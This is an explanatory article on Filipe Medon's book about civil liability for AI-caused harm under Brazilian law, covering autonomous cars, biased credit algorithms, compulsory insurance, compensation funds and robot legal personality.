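# Filipe Medon's "Inteligência Artificial e Responsabilidade Civil: autonomia, riscos e solidariedade"

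## What is the book, and how did it come to be written?

*Inteligência Artificial e Responsabilidade Civil* (2020), by Filipe Medon, is a Brazilian law book about who must compensate people harmed by artificial intelligence. JusPodivm, of Salvador, published it with the subtitle *autonomia, riscos e solidariedade* ("autonomy, risks and solidarity"). Medon writes mostly about systems that learn, which can produce results their developers did not foresee. If such a result injures someone, it is not obvious who should pay, and Medon considers the producer, the developer, the owner, the user and the robot itself. He concludes that Brazil's existing law can handle these cases, provided that courts and scholars work out how to apply it. He then considers insurance, compensation funds and legal personality for machines as possible additions.

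Medon first developed the argument in his master's dissertation, *Inteligência Artificial e danos* (2019), at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ). The university's library lists it under Affonso because he signed it with his full name, Filipe José Medon Affonso.

### Civil liability in Brazil

Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm. It is separate from criminal punishment, though a single road accident can lead to both. Brazil's general rules are in the Civil Code of 2002. Article 186 covers anyone who, by a voluntary act or omission, negligence or imprudence, violates another person's right and causes harm, including purely moral harm such as humiliation. Article 927 requires that person to compensate for the harm. Under this ordinary rule, a claimant must prove the harm, the defendant's fault, and a causal link between the two. Brazilian lawyers call this rule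 *responsabilidade subjetiva*, or fault-based liability.

Strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*) does not require fault, but the victim must still prove harm and causation. Under Article 927, it applies in cases specified by statute and where the defendant's normal activity, by its nature, creates a risk to the rights of others. The second category is deliberately open, so judges must decide which activities are risky enough without a list in the Code.

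The Consumer Protection Code of 1990 is the most important statute of the first sort. Its articles 12 and 14 make suppliers liable, regardless of fault, for harm caused by a defective product or service. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people can legitimately expect. The manufacturer avoids liability by proving that it never put the product on the market, that there was no defect, or that the victim or a third party was solely to blame. Article 17 protects every victim of the accident, so a pedestrian injured by a defective car can sue even if someone else bought it. In Portuguese, this liability is called *fato do produto ou do serviço*, which can fairly be translated as "product or service liability".

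Presumed fault is between the two systems. Liability still depends on fault, but the defendant has to prove there was none. Brazil's Supreme Court long applied this kind of presumption to employers whose employees had negligently hurt someone, until the 2002 Code made employers strictly liable.

Suppose a delivery robot teaches itself a shortcut along a pavement and knocks down a pedestrian. Under fault-based liability, the pedestrian has to show that someone was careless, and if the developer tested the robot properly, there may be no such person. Presumed fault helps a little because the developer must produce the test records, but the developer wins if those records are good. Under strict liability, careful testing is no defence, but the pedestrian may still face a dispute over whether the robot was "defective", because a robot that learns may be working just as its maker intended. Medon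 raises this difficulty in the dissertation's introduction, where he asks whether such harms are defects at all.

Other Brazilian scholars have also found the traditional liability categories hard to apply to AI. Chagas, in *A responsabilidade civil e os desafios jurídicos na utilização de sistemas*, considers fault-based liability inadequate for such complex and opaque systems. According to *Interação ser humano-máquina* (2022), an article on autonomous vehicles, the way people create, develop and use the technology makes it hard even to identify a responsible party. Fornasier (2022), in *Questões fundamentais acerca da responsabilidade civil da inteligência artificial*, starts from the hypothesis that a law based only on fault, or only on strict liability, can leave gaps in liability or discourage innovation.

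### The author and the dissertation

Medon holds a master's degree and a doctorate in civil law from UERJ and teaches the subject at FGV Direito Rio, a law school in Rio de Janeiro, according to his CyberBRICS profile, *Filipe Medon*. His slides for Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, *O conceito de inteligência artificial e o direito à imagem*, also list a research post at CTS-FGV and past membership of the Commission of Jurists, the Senate's expert group on AI legislation.

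Medon was publishing on AI before he finished the dissertation. He and Chiara de Teffé wrote a chapter on whether company directors are liable for decisions they take with the help of AI. It appeared in 2019 in *Inteligência Artificial e Direito*, edited by Frazão and Mulholland, and he is still among the contributors in the second edition. He also contributed to a 2020 collection on civil law and AI edited by Tepedino and Silva. His chapter on civil liability in Bill 2338/2023, the Brazilian AI bill, appeared in *Inteligência Artificial e Desafios Regulatórios* (Bioni, Alves and colleagues, 2026).

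The dissertation is 268 leaves long. Anderson Schreiber, a professor of civil law at UERJ, supervised it and sat on the examining panel with Milena Donato Oliva of UERJ and Caitlin Sampaio Mulholland of the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro. The panel approved it on 5 December 2019.

Medon describes the subject as extremely new, with little Brazilian literature, and his bibliography reflects this. Eleven of its entries are chapters from a single volume that Mulholland had just edited with Ana Frazão, including one by Medon himself. Two of the other chapters matter a good deal to his argument. In one, Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva maintain that, for now, AI has new effects on daily life but does not call for new legal solutions. In the other, Mulholland stresses how hard it would be to build a new theory of liability for AI and proposes compulsory insurance and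 compensation funds, so that victims of fully autonomous decisions still recover their whole loss. Medon largely follows Tepedino and Silva on existing law and takes Mulholland's proposals as a starting point for his last chapter.

Medon limits the book to liability, though he does not present it as the most important legal question about AI. He reports and accepts the view of the Italian civil lawyer Pietro Perlingieri, from an interview in Rio in September 2019, that AI will affect the whole of law and that liability is merely the part easiest to grasp.

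The introduction begins with "Cérebro Eletrônico", a 1969 song by Gilberto Gil about an electronic brain that does almost everything but can neither speak nor walk. Medon remarks that fifty years later it does both. He then describes AI's use in fields including medicine, policing, religion and perfume-making before turning to the harm it can cause. His best documented example is a test of an AI system in a Rio court that handles tax debts. Medon cites a study by Judge Fábio Ribeiro Porto, which found that the system processed 6,619 cases in a little over three days, work that would have taken one clerk two years and five months. It made mistakes in 3 of them, while the human error rate was about 15%. Medon also repeats a figure of 1,400% for the gain in speed, which must be a mistake, because the system took 25 seconds to complete steps that take a person 35 minutes, making it 84 times as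 fast.

Medon uses the tax court to concede that machines can be efficient and that efficiency is easy to measure. But he doubts that they are neutral, because a system that learns from biased records will repeat the bias. Much of the later argument depends on this doubt.

### From dissertation to book

The 2020 volume has 448 pages. In the title, *responsabilidade civil* has replaced the dissertation's *danos* ("harms"). The dissertation and the book have the same twenty numbered headings, in the same words and order.

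JusPodivm's visible additions are a preface by Tepedino, a presentation by Schreiber and an afterword by Carlos Affonso Souza. All three contributed to Medon's training. Tepedino was a full professor and former director of the law faculty at UERJ, according to the author notes in *Desafios da inteligência artificial em matéria de responsabilidade civil* (Tepedino and Silva, 2019). In the dissertation, Medon thanks him for advice at the start of the master's course and Souza for introducing him to the law of new technologies while he was an undergraduate. Their names show which school of civil law the book belongs to, but their ties to Medon mean they are not independent reviewers.

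The cover also advertises an analysis of the impact of the Covid-19 pandemic and a treatment of Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018. The pandemic analysis must be new, since the panel met before the pandemic. It has no heading of its own, so Medon must have worked it into the existing sections. The dissertation already covered the data protection law. The Affonso abstract mentions rights to an explanation and a review of automated decisions, and the bibliography has many titles on the 2018 law.

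UERJ's public file omits the body chapters, so it is harder to judge how much Medon rewrote within each section. The page counts exaggerate the growth because a dissertation leaf holds more text than a printed book page. The introduction grew from 23 leaves to 42 pages, slightly more than in proportion to the whole, so some of the new writing is probably there.

The catalogue record inside the 2020 volume has no edition number, and the CyberBRICS profile lists the book without a date or an edition. The dates and contents of any revised editions have not been found.

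### Structure and method

The three chapters are very unequal in length. The page numbers below come from the contents list in Medon.

| Chapter | Pages | Length | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Artificial intelligence and autonomy | 71–136 | 66 | 20% |
| 2. Civil liability for harm caused by AI | 137–326 | 190 | 57% |
| 3. Alternative and complementary solutions | 327–402 | 76 | 23% |

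In the first chapter, Medon explains machine learning and neural networks, then describes a machine's autonomy as "purely technological" because, although the system learns and surprises its makers, it has no will of its own. He reasons that however autonomous it becomes, it always serves some human interest, so whoever has that interest should bear the risks to a greater or lesser extent.

The second chapter covers harm from autonomous cars (77 pages) and from biased algorithms (107 pages). For each, Medon describes the source of the harm in detail before asking who is liable and on what legal basis. The part on cars goes through the six levels of driving automation defined by the engineering body SAE, a German statute on automated driving, and the "trolley problem", the philosophers' puzzle about whom to save when a collision is unavoidable. It ends with 40 pages on who pays. The part on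 algorithms covers data mining, profiling and the right to an explanation, then gives 19 pages to liability. The legal answer to the book's main question therefore takes up roughly 60 of the chapter's 190 pages. The preparation is long because Medon thinks that the right rule depends on the type of system and on how autonomous it is, and a reader cannot apply such a rule without knowing how the system works.

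Chapter 2 covers the law as it stands (*de lege lata*). Chapter 3 covers law that Brazil might adopt (*de lege ferenda*), with sections of about 25 pages each on solidarity as a guiding principle, legal personality, and insurance and funds.

Medon uses a method that Brazilian scholars call civil-constitutional. It holds that the principles of the 1988 Constitution, including human dignity and social solidarity, bind private persons in their dealings with one another as well as the state. Judges should interpret open rules, such as the Civil Code's clause on risky activities, in light of these principles. To justify this approach, Medon quotes Tepedino, who argues that general principles, unlike detailed regulation, can keep up with inventions that legislators never imagined. The book concludes from this approach that the law's main aim should be to compensate victims for their whole loss,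 and that society may spread the cost of technological risk among its members.

The method is limited because a court cannot use the principle that a victim deserves compensation to decide whether the developer or the owner should pay. Medon needs the ordinary rules of the two codes to settle that.

The book draws throughout on material from the United States, France, the United Kingdom, Italy, Portugal and Germany, but Medon says he is not doing comparative law. He turned to foreign authors because there were so few Brazilian ones. A real comparison would have required a much closer study of how each rule works in its own country, and he warns that without such study a writer ends up transplanting foreign solutions into Brazil uncritically. He therefore uses the German statute and the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics as sources of ideas and makes no claim about how well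 they have worked.

The Affonso dissertation also cites sources that are unusual for a work on Brazilian private law. Its epigraph is from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who thinks the greatest danger is that people decide too early that they understand AI. The bibliography lists Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, on the goals that advanced systems might develop, and *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Medon accessed both on 7 October 2019, about two months before the panel met. These sources had little effect on the plan of the work. The main text of the introduction mentions human extinction in only one sentence, a warning from Stephen Hawking, and Medon goes on to analyse car accidents and discrimination by algorithm.

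## Who is liable under existing Brazilian law, according to Medon?

Medon argues that the supplier is generally liable. For both harms he studies, car accidents and discrimination by algorithms, he takes the Consumer Protection Code's liability for defective products and services as the main rule. Other rules, some strict and some fault-based, complement it as the facts require. He bases this view on an account of what it means for a machine to be autonomous.

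### Autonomy and the trouble with fault

Faria (2022), in *A Responsabilidade Civil na Inteligência Artificial*, contrasts ordinary programs, which follow instructions a programmer wrote, with "learners", algorithms that create other algorithms. A learner works by trial and error, recording its results and adjusting itself, so its behaviour depends on the data it has processed as well as the code its makers wrote.

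Medon considers a machine autonomous when it can surprise its developers, and the legal problem starts with that autonomy. The Affonso dissertation uses an example from the historian Yuval Noah Harari to show that such a machine need not be conscious. A human taxi driver can enjoy the radio and look at the stars, and a self-driving car cannot, but in practice all that matters is whether each can take a passenger from A to B quickly, safely and cheaply.

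A machine's unpredictable behavior undermines fault-based liability because negligence usually means failing to guard against a danger one should have foreseen. The victim also has to prove negligence. Fernandes (2025), in *Responsabilidade civil e inteligência artificial*, notes that component manufacturers, programmers, suppliers of training data, and users who adapted the machine may all have shaped it. Often only the developers understand how it works.

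### One technology, several regimes

Medon doubts that any single regime, including strict liability, can fit all AI, because liability depends on the type of system and its degree of autonomy. His examples are robot nannies, toys, factory robots, hotel receptionists and chatbots. Existing law already gives a reason to separate them, since a child injured by a toy is the victim of a consumer product, while a worker injured by a factory robot will usually claim against an employer.

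In the 2020 article *Responsabilidade civil e regulação de novas tecnologias*, Chiara de Teffé and Medon discuss a fault-based example, in which a company director hands a decision to an algorithm. Article 1,016 of the Civil Code makes directors liable for fault, and article 1,011 requires the care that an active and honest person takes in his own business. A director may breach that duty by adopting a system without knowing how it works, failing to monitor it, or ignoring it. For example, if the company has agreed that an algorithm will vet its business partners, a director who overrides a bad rating may be liable for the loss. But the duty concerns how directors decide, so a careful director is not liable even if the system does harm. A customer harmed by the same decision might still have a strict liability claim against the company, so the liability rule for the same error can depend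 on who sues whom.

The same article lists eight candidates for liability: the holder of the intellectual property, the producer or designer, the seller, the operator, the owner, the user, whoever trained the machine, and the robot itself. Teffé and Medon see no general way to choose among them and expect the answer to vary from case to case.

Teffé and Medon then consider two possible grounds for liability in the Civil Code. One is Article 936, which makes the owner or keeper of an animal liable unless he proves that the victim was at fault or that force majeure intervened. The analogy with AI is attractive because a dog's owner cannot fully predict what the dog will do either. Paulius Čerka and colleagues, whom Teffé and Medon cite, reject it, arguing that an algorithm is closer to human reasoning than to instinct. This objection should carry little weight for Medon, who denies that machines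 have a will. A better objection is that a dog's owner controls the dog, whereas the maker of a learning system may keep more control over it, through updates, than its owner ever has.

The other basis for liability is article 927's clause on risky activities. Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva think it is, in principle, the right solution for the widespread use of AI, but they reject "indiscriminate and unreflective" appeals to it. A court has to examine each activity in its context. They also accept that every supplier in the consumer chain can be liable for a defective product or service, if the claimant establishes the other elements of liability.

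This is why they see no need for new legal solutions. On their view, a court can apply article 927 to a driverless lorry without any amendment and only has to decide how dangerous such lorries are. Anderson Schreiber, Medon's supervisor, reads the clause as covering activities with a high degree of risk, such as work with explosives or nuclear energy. On that reading, the clause would rarely cover a chatbot.

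Medon agrees with Tepedino and Silva but expects applying existing rules to be demanding, because AI raises questions of data protection and ethics that liability law alone cannot settle. He wants Brazil to have a national AI strategy and expects a lot of new legislation around the world.

Fernandes is less confident and finds the present rules not fully adequate, mainly because it may be impossible to prove that an act caused the harm. This is a serious problem for Medon, since even strict liability requires proof of causation. Teffé and Medon mention a possible reply in Fernando Noronha's theory of "aggravated" strict liability. In special cases, this theory requires neither fault nor a causal link, provided that the harm is a typical risk of the activity. They suggest it only for specific situations, and a court that adopted it for AI would go well beyond applying the codes as they stand.

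### Autonomous cars

Medon starts from the SAE scale, which ranks cars by how much of the driving the system does.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or briefly intervenes | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly |
| 3 | Drives in defined conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
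| 4 | Drives in defined conditions and can stop safely unaided | Need not intervene in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Need not drive at all |

The scale helps show why autonomy might affect liability. Up to level 2 there is still a driver, who is at fault in the ordinary way if they stop watching the road. At level 3, disputes will often be about the handover and whether the car alerted the driver in time. At levels 4 and 5, the person inside may be a passenger who did nothing a court could criticise, so a claim against the supplier matters much more.

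Gastaldo (2025), in *Responsabilidade civil por danos causados por sistemas de inteligência artificial*, disputes the premise, arguing that for now a machine's degree of autonomy does not change its legal classification, because somebody developed or operated it for a purpose. Medon also holds that machines always serve some human interest, so their views are closer than they seem. Autonomy may decide whether the person in the driver's seat is liable, but it may change little for the manufacturer, since article 12 of the Consumer Protection Code covers both defective brakes and defective driving software.

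Medon expects autonomous cars to reduce accidents but not eliminate them, and to cause some new kinds of harm. Affonso cites a forecast of 80% fewer accidents from an October 2015 report by the consultancy KPMG, which is based on removing the causes connected with human drivers. Gastaldo cites a later press count of 17 deaths in the United States, up to June 2023, in accidents involving Teslas on Autopilot. That count cannot test the forecast because it doesn't include distance driven and Autopilot requires a supervising driver.

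Medon treats product liability as the general rule for these cars. He says other strict or fault-based rules will complement it, depending on factors such as the reciprocity of risks, meaning whether the parties exposed each other to comparable danger. The usual reasoning is that someone who imposes a one-sided danger should pay for the harm even without proof of fault, while people who endanger each other equally should pay only if they were careless.

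Two cases show how this could work in Brazil. Both are illustrations and neither is Medon's.

In the first example, a level 4 self-driving car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. Under articles 12 and 17 of the Consumer Protection Code, the pedestrian can sue the manufacturer even though she did not buy the car. She must prove her injury and that the car caused it. The manufacturer then has to prove a defence, such as the absence of a defect. If a taxi company was operating the car, she can also sue the company for a defective service under article 14.

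A private owner is not a supplier, so a claim against the owner has to rest on the Civil Code. The risk is not reciprocal, because a pedestrian poses no comparable danger to a car, and this is a reason to apply the strict liability rule for risky activities in article 927. Gastaldo sees no difficulty in applying that rule to autonomous cars. If the court disagreed, the pedestrian would need to show under article 186 that the owner was careless, perhaps by ignoring a safety update.

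In the second case, two privately owned level 4 cars collide at a junction and both owners are hurt. Each had exposed the other to the same kind of danger. If the strict rule applied between them, each would owe the other compensation simply for having a car on the road, and there would be no basis for preferring one owner's claim. Articles 186 and 927 provide a basis if one owner was careless, for example by skipping essential maintenance. If neither was careless, neither has to compensate the other.

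Both owners can still sue the manufacturers under article 12 and, for the other owner's car, article 17. A manufacturer cannot rely on reciprocity, because it faced no danger at the junction. The fault-based rule therefore applies only between the owners, and the manufacturers would probably pay most of the compensation.

A collision between a driverless car and a human-driven one would be harder to resolve. If driverless cars turn out to be much safer, the human driver imposes the greater risk, and an argument from reciprocity could favour the driverless car's owner.

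### Is harmful learned behaviour a defect?

The main rule requires a defect, and a machine that learns to do something harmful does not obviously have one. Teffé and Medon set out a distinction by Juliana Campos, who writes on Portuguese law. Some robots cause harm because of faulty design, manufacture or instructions, and product liability fits them well. Others cause harm because they are autonomous. Campos writes of these, "não é defeito, é feitio", roughly "it's not a flaw, it's the way it is". An unexpected response from a deep-learning robot may not result from any failure by its producer.

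Brazilian law has a fairly good reply, because article 12 tests whether a product is as safe as people can legitimately expect, whatever its maker planned. A car that learns to pass within 20 centimetres of cyclists is less safe than anyone is entitled to expect, even if it is learning exactly as its maker intended. The reply is weaker when a car that generally drives better than people makes a rare misjudgement. No car is perfectly safe, so one crash does not show that this car was less safe than people can expect. The victim also cannot prove a defect just by pointing to a safer rival, because article 12 provides that a product is not defective merely because a better one has come onto the market. Article 12 does not specify whether the car has to match an average human driver.

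Teffé and Medon, citing Caitlin Mulholland, report the American lawyer David Vladeck's proposal to presume a defect from the harm itself. Brazilian law already goes part of the way by requiring the manufacturer to prove that there was no defect. This is harder to prove when the system is opaque, because a company that cannot explain why its car swerved will struggle to show that nothing was wrong with it.

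The maker may reply that even the most advanced science could not have detected the danger when the product went on sale. Lawyers call such a danger a development risk. The Consumer Protection Code does not mention it, and Teffé and Medon give the arguments for and against this defence without taking a side. The argument for it is that nobody can legitimately expect more safety than the best technology of the day allowed, so the product was not defective. The argument against it is that the consumer alone would bear the uncertainty of a technology he does not fully understand, even after using the product normally.

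Mulholland instead suggests that social solidarity could justify making the companies pay precisely because the developers could not have foreseen the harm when they wrote the program, the machine then learned without human help, and nobody can explain how it reached its decision. She concedes that this might discourage investment in fully autonomous systems.

The danger is also hard to call unknowable because a company that sells a learning machine knows that the machine's behaviour may change after the sale, though not which harmful behaviour it will learn. A drug company, by contrast, may have no idea that a medicine is harmful. Courts could describe the risk broadly, as unforeseen behaviour, in which case the company knew about it, or narrowly, in which case nearly every learned harm was unknowable and the development risk defence could defeat most claims. The broad description better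 suits Medon's commitment to full compensation, though he does not adopt it in the article with Teffé. Faria still listed development risk as a "possible" defence in 2022.

### Biased algorithms and credit scoring

Medon's other main subject is profiling, the use of algorithms to classify people in a database for a particular purpose. One of his examples is the American retailer Target, which correctly inferred from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant and sent her coupons for expectant mothers, which is how her father found out. The harm came from how the company used the inference.

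Many inferences are wrong, and Medon considers non-causal correlations, where two things vary together but neither causes the other, extremely dangerous. In credit scoring, for example, Affonso cites systems that discriminated by location, nationality and gender.

Suppose a bank trains a system on its past loans, and the system lowers the score of everyone in one district because borrowers there default more often. Living in the district does not cause default, though low wages might, and an applicant with a steady income loses the loan because of her neighbours' defaults. If most residents are black, the system can also discriminate by race without using race as a variable. All of this can happen without the programmers intending it. Teffé and Medon quote Danilo Doneda and colleagues, who trace discrimination both to biased data and to the practice of sorting people into groups.

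The applicant probably sees only the refusal. The bank may treat its formula as a trade secret, and if the system learns, even the bank's own staff may not know why the score fell. Medon calls this opacity the "black box", a term he takes from the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale.

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Law (LGPD) gives the applicant some help by letting her request a review of any decision based solely on automated processing that affects her interests, expressly including decisions about credit profiles. The bank must also provide clear information about its criteria and procedures on request, subject to trade secret protection. Some scholars find a "right to explanation" in the article, based on the law's principle of transparency.

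The right to a review does not guarantee a human reviewer. In July 2019 a presidential veto removed a provision for one, after Brasscom, an industry association, argued that it would harm start-ups and discourage the use of AI. A bank may therefore be able to answer a complaint about one algorithm by running another. A commentator whom Teffé and Medon quote calls this a contradiction "to say the least". Recital 71 of the European data protection regulation, by contrast, refers to a right to human intervention.

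Neither right entitles the applicant to compensation. For that, Medon again relies mainly on the Consumer Protection Code. She could argue that the bank supplied a defective service, contrary to article 14. An explanation would help her prove it, because she can hardly show that she was refused the loan because of her address unless she knows that the system used it. Medon also says that unjustified discrimination may itself be a harm, which could matter a great deal to an applicant who cannot prove that a fair system would have approved her.

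In 2014, before the LGPD existed, the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional questions, held that credit scoring is lawful without the consumer's consent. It also held that using excessive or sensitive information can lead to strict liability for moral harm. The decision supports Medon's claim that judges can adapt existing rules, although a self-learning system makes it harder to find out which information affected the score.

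Medon ends the discussion of algorithms with a section headed "por um sistema dual" ("towards a dual system"). The meaning of the phrase is uncertain because the dissertation's abstract and introduction do not define it, and Teffé and Medon do not use it. The abstract says that both strict and fault-based rules complement consumer liability, but it does not call that combination "dual". The Commission of Jurists drafted its two-tier rule in 2022, so that rule does not show what Medon meant in 2019.

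## Why does the book look beyond liability to insurance, funds and legal personality?

Although Medon thinks existing rules can deal with the harm AI causes, he spends a chapter on rules that Brazil does not have. One reason, given in the abstract of the Affonso dissertation, is that some people argue that traditional rules cannot cope with the growing risk, so the alternatives deserve study. Almeida Junior and Reinas (2023), in *Responsabilidade civil de algoritmos*, reach roughly that conclusion about Brazilian legislation. But Medon disagrees, so this argument can't fully explain his interest in new schemes.

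A better explanation is that a liability rule establishes who owes the victim money but doesn't ensure that the victim receives it. Salles and Costa (2023), in *A securitização dos danos causados por inteligência artificial*, point out that individual lawsuits are slow and costly, and that a judgment is worth only what the defendant can pay. Medon and Caitlin Mulholland both want full compensation, and he takes her 2019 proposal for insurance and funds as his starting point. On this reading, the two parts of the book are consistent, because chapter 2 is about who owes compensation and chapter 3 is about how to make sure it gets paid.

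This explanation is incomplete, because Mulholland was writing about fully autonomous decisions, where she doubted that the ordinary rules would work. Salles and Costa report that she thinks liability for things in a person's keeping fits badly, because the keeper does not control an autonomous system, and that she expects danger or defect to be hard to establish. Her two tools are therefore also meant for cases in which there may be no one liable. The explanation also doesn't cover legal personality, which is a proposal about who owes the money. If existing law already makes someone liable, Brazil has no obvious need to make the robot liable.

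### Social solidarity

Medon builds the chapter on social solidarity, the idea that society should share the losses technology causes. Its basis is article 3 of the 1988 Constitution, which makes a "free, just and solidary society" one of the Republic's fundamental objectives. Social solidarity is different from *responsabilidade solidária*, or joint and several liability, under which a victim can claim the whole sum from any of several debtors.

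Medon takes the link between solidarity and compensation from Maria Celina Bodin de Moraes, a civil lawyer who taught him at UERJ. In a 2006 article that the Affonso dissertation quotes at length, she argues that in more and more cases civil liability no longer serves its old purpose of identifying a culprit. The loss moves from the victim to the person whose activity created the mere "occasion" for harm, even if that person did nothing wrong. They can then pass the cost on to the community, for example by charging more for a service.

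Anderson Schreiber goes further in a passage that Salles and Costa quote. He thinks the law already treats everyone as causing harm and being at fault for it, and that the necessary next step is for everyone to repair it.

Bodin de Moraes's argument works well for a large company, which can spread the loss by adding a little to the price of every car. It works less well for a private owner, who has no customers, or for a start-up that goes bankrupt after its first serious accident. Insurance and funds can spread the loss in those cases too.

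Solidarity leaves open how widely to spread the cost of compensation, for example among the buyers of one product, a whole industry or all taxpayers. Medon's premise about human interests favours charging the people who make, sell or use the systems. It is harder to reconcile with a fund financed by general taxation, unless the public as a whole benefits enough for its interest to count as the one served.

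### Compulsory insurance

Insurance turns a rare large loss into a regular small payment. Suppose 10,000 delivery robots cause 20 accidents a year, each costing R$200,000. An annual premium of R$400 per robot would cover the R$4 million total, before the insurer's expenses and profit. No single operator has to pay R$200,000, and the victim's compensation no longer depends on which operator's robot was involved.

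It also matters to the victim that the insurance is compulsory. Under article 788 of the Civil Code, as it stood when Medon wrote, an insurer paid the injured person directly if the law required the policy. For voluntary policies, as Salles and Costa explain, the Superior Court of Justice does not let a victim sue the insurer alone. (Law 15,040 of 2024 has since replaced the Code's chapter on insurance.)

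There is less agreement on who should take out the policy. Rosenvald (2022), in *O seguro e as tecnologias digitais emergentes*, asks whether it should be the owner or lessee, as with cars, or the manufacturer. In its 2017 resolution on robotics, Medon's main foreign source here, the European Parliament notes that motor insurance covers human acts and failures, and says that a scheme for robots should take account of every potential element in the chain of responsibility. There is a good case for making the manufacturer insure, since it knows the system best and can cover a whole fleet at once. A rule for owners might be easier to enforce where the state already registers owners, as it does for cars.

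Medon stresses that compulsory insurance is not new in Brazil, where Pedro Alvim published a book on it in 1972. The obvious precedent is DPVAT, the motor insurance scheme that Congress created in 1974. Vehicle owners paid a flat annual premium set by vehicle class, and anyone injured in a road accident could claim by proving the accident and the injury, regardless of fault. Ordinary liability insurance pays only if the insured person is liable. If a court decides that a robot's learned behaviour was not a defect, and finds nobody else liable, a liability insurer owes the victim nothing. An AI scheme would have to pay without a finding of liability, as DPVAT did, to help in the cases that worried Mulholland.

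DPVAT is also a warning. It paid at most R$13,500 for a death or permanent disability, far less than full compensation, so victims still had to sue for the rest. It was also politically unstable. In November 2019, weeks before the panel approved Medon's dissertation, the federal government issued a measure to abolish it, but the Supreme Court suspended the measure in December. Owners stopped paying premiums in 2021, and there was no money left to cover accidents after mid-November 2023. Congress created a replacement, SPVAT, in May 2024 but repealed it that December, before owners had paid anything into it.

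Medon calls insurance a very promising path, but warns in the Affonso introduction that accidents may increase because people who trust their insurance take less care. He cites Maurice Schellekens, who writes about self-driving cars. The objection seems weaker for the occupant of a fully driverless car, who does little driving. It is more serious for the manufacturer, which might test less if an insurer will pay for accidents.

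Salles and Costa reply that insurance can also prevent harm. Motor insurers already use sensors to warn customers who speed, and Salles and Costa propose audits, alerts and technical inspections for AI. They also point to rules in the Civil Code that deny cover to people who deliberately increase the risk. Those rules don't quite address Medon's worry about ordinary carelessness, and an insurer that refuses to pay also leaves the victim without money. It would be better for the insurer to pay the victim and then raise the careless company's premium or recover the money from it.

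Insurers may be unwilling to cover AI at all. According to Rosenvald, they are reluctant to cover risks they have no experience of measuring, and new technologies are likely to pose such risks. He suggests capping liability at a fixed sum, as with compulsory motor insurance. A cap makes the risk easier to price, but the losses of the most seriously injured people exceed it.

### Compensation funds

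A compensation fund is money set aside for victims whom other arrangements don't fully compensate. For Rosenvald, its two main purposes are to pay when the robot is uninsured or can't be identified, and to cover losses above the insured sum. DPVAT also served the first purpose, because the law required its insurers to pay jointly for accidents involving unidentified vehicles.

The European Parliament listed several ways to set up and finance a fund. It could cover all intelligent autonomous robots, or each category could have its own fund. Contributors could pay once, when a robot goes on the market, or periodically during its life. Parliament also asked the Commission to consider limiting the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contribute. This would encourage them to join, but victims would receive full compensation only if the fund paid whatever the contributors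 no longer owed. A flat contribution would also make careful companies subsidise careless ones.

Contributions are easier to collect if the state knows which robots exist. Matos (2021), writing in Portugal, therefore combines compulsory insurance with a compulsory register of robots and a guarantee fund. This scheme suits delivery robots better than the credit-scoring systems Medon also studies. A bank can run thousands of copies of the same program, and an applicant who never learns why she was refused a loan will not know she can claim from a fund.

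This example, which is mine rather than Medon's, shows how the arrangements differ. A start-up builds and runs delivery robots, and one of them hits a cyclist, whose lost earnings and medical costs total R$200,000. The start-up is liable but bankrupt. If its creditors recover 5% of what it owes them, the cyclist gets R$10,000. If the law had required the start-up to hold insurance with a limit of R$150,000 and had given her a direct claim against the insurer, the insurer would pay her R$150,000 despite the bankruptcy. A fund for losses above the limit could pay most or all of the remaining R$50,000.

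Now suppose the robot drives off and nobody can tell which company it belonged to. The cyclist probably has no one to sue. Every robot in the city may be insured, but she does not know which insurer to claim from. Only the fund can help, and only if its rules let her claim by proving that some robot hit her.

Her case is harder if she knows the company and it is solvent, but the court finds no defect or other ground of liability. Rosenvald describes funds as protecting people who are entitled to compensation under the liability rules but cannot obtain it. Such a fund would pay her nothing. Mulholland's aim would require a fund that pays even when nobody is liable, which would be much more expensive and more like social security than a supplement to civil liability.

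Medon leaves these details to public policy. On the last page of his conclusion, which Salles and Costa quote, he still finds the approach promising but says it raises many questions, including who should buy the insurance and who should pay for the funds.

### Electronic personality

The most controversial proposal in the chapter also comes from the 2017 resolution. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long term, a specific legal status for robots, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous ones would be "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. Medon says the European Union "already" has a resolution to this effect, which gives it rather too much weight, because the resolution was not binding and personality was one of several options Parliament asked the Commission to assess.

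The case for giving robots legal personality is mostly practical. If the robot owed compensation and had its own assets, a victim would not need to find out whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the owner was responsible. Marco Aurélio de Castro Júnior, whose 2009 doctoral thesis is in Medon's bibliography, thought it an advantage that nobody would have to seek out the people who made or sold the robot. The robot would not need to be conscious. The philosopher Mathias Risse, in a passage quoted in a footnote to the Affonso introduction, observes that companies own property and are legally responsible for their acts without being conscious.

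One weakness of the comparison with companies is that people put money into a company and run it, while a robot has no money unless someone gives it some. If the law makes its manufacturer do so, the result is a compensation fund held in the robot's name. Negri (2020), in *Robôs como pessoas*, argues that lawmakers can set money aside for victims without creating a new legal person.

Giving robots legal personality could even leave victims worse off. If a robot has R$50,000 and causes a loss of R$200,000, the victim is R$150,000 short unless someone else is also liable. Castro Júnior's supposed advantage is then the main problem, because the victim cannot recover the rest from the people who profited from the robot.

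Medon begins his discussion with a warning from the American legal scholar Jack Balkin that he says anyone considering granting AI legal personality must keep in mind. Balkin argues that people who deal with robots and AI systems are dealing with the people who deploy them, even if they do not realise it. For example, a customer who argues with a shop's chatbot is dealing with the shop. This fits Medon's premise about human interests, and together the two points suggest that the law should not let a machine shield those who benefit from it against a victim's claims.

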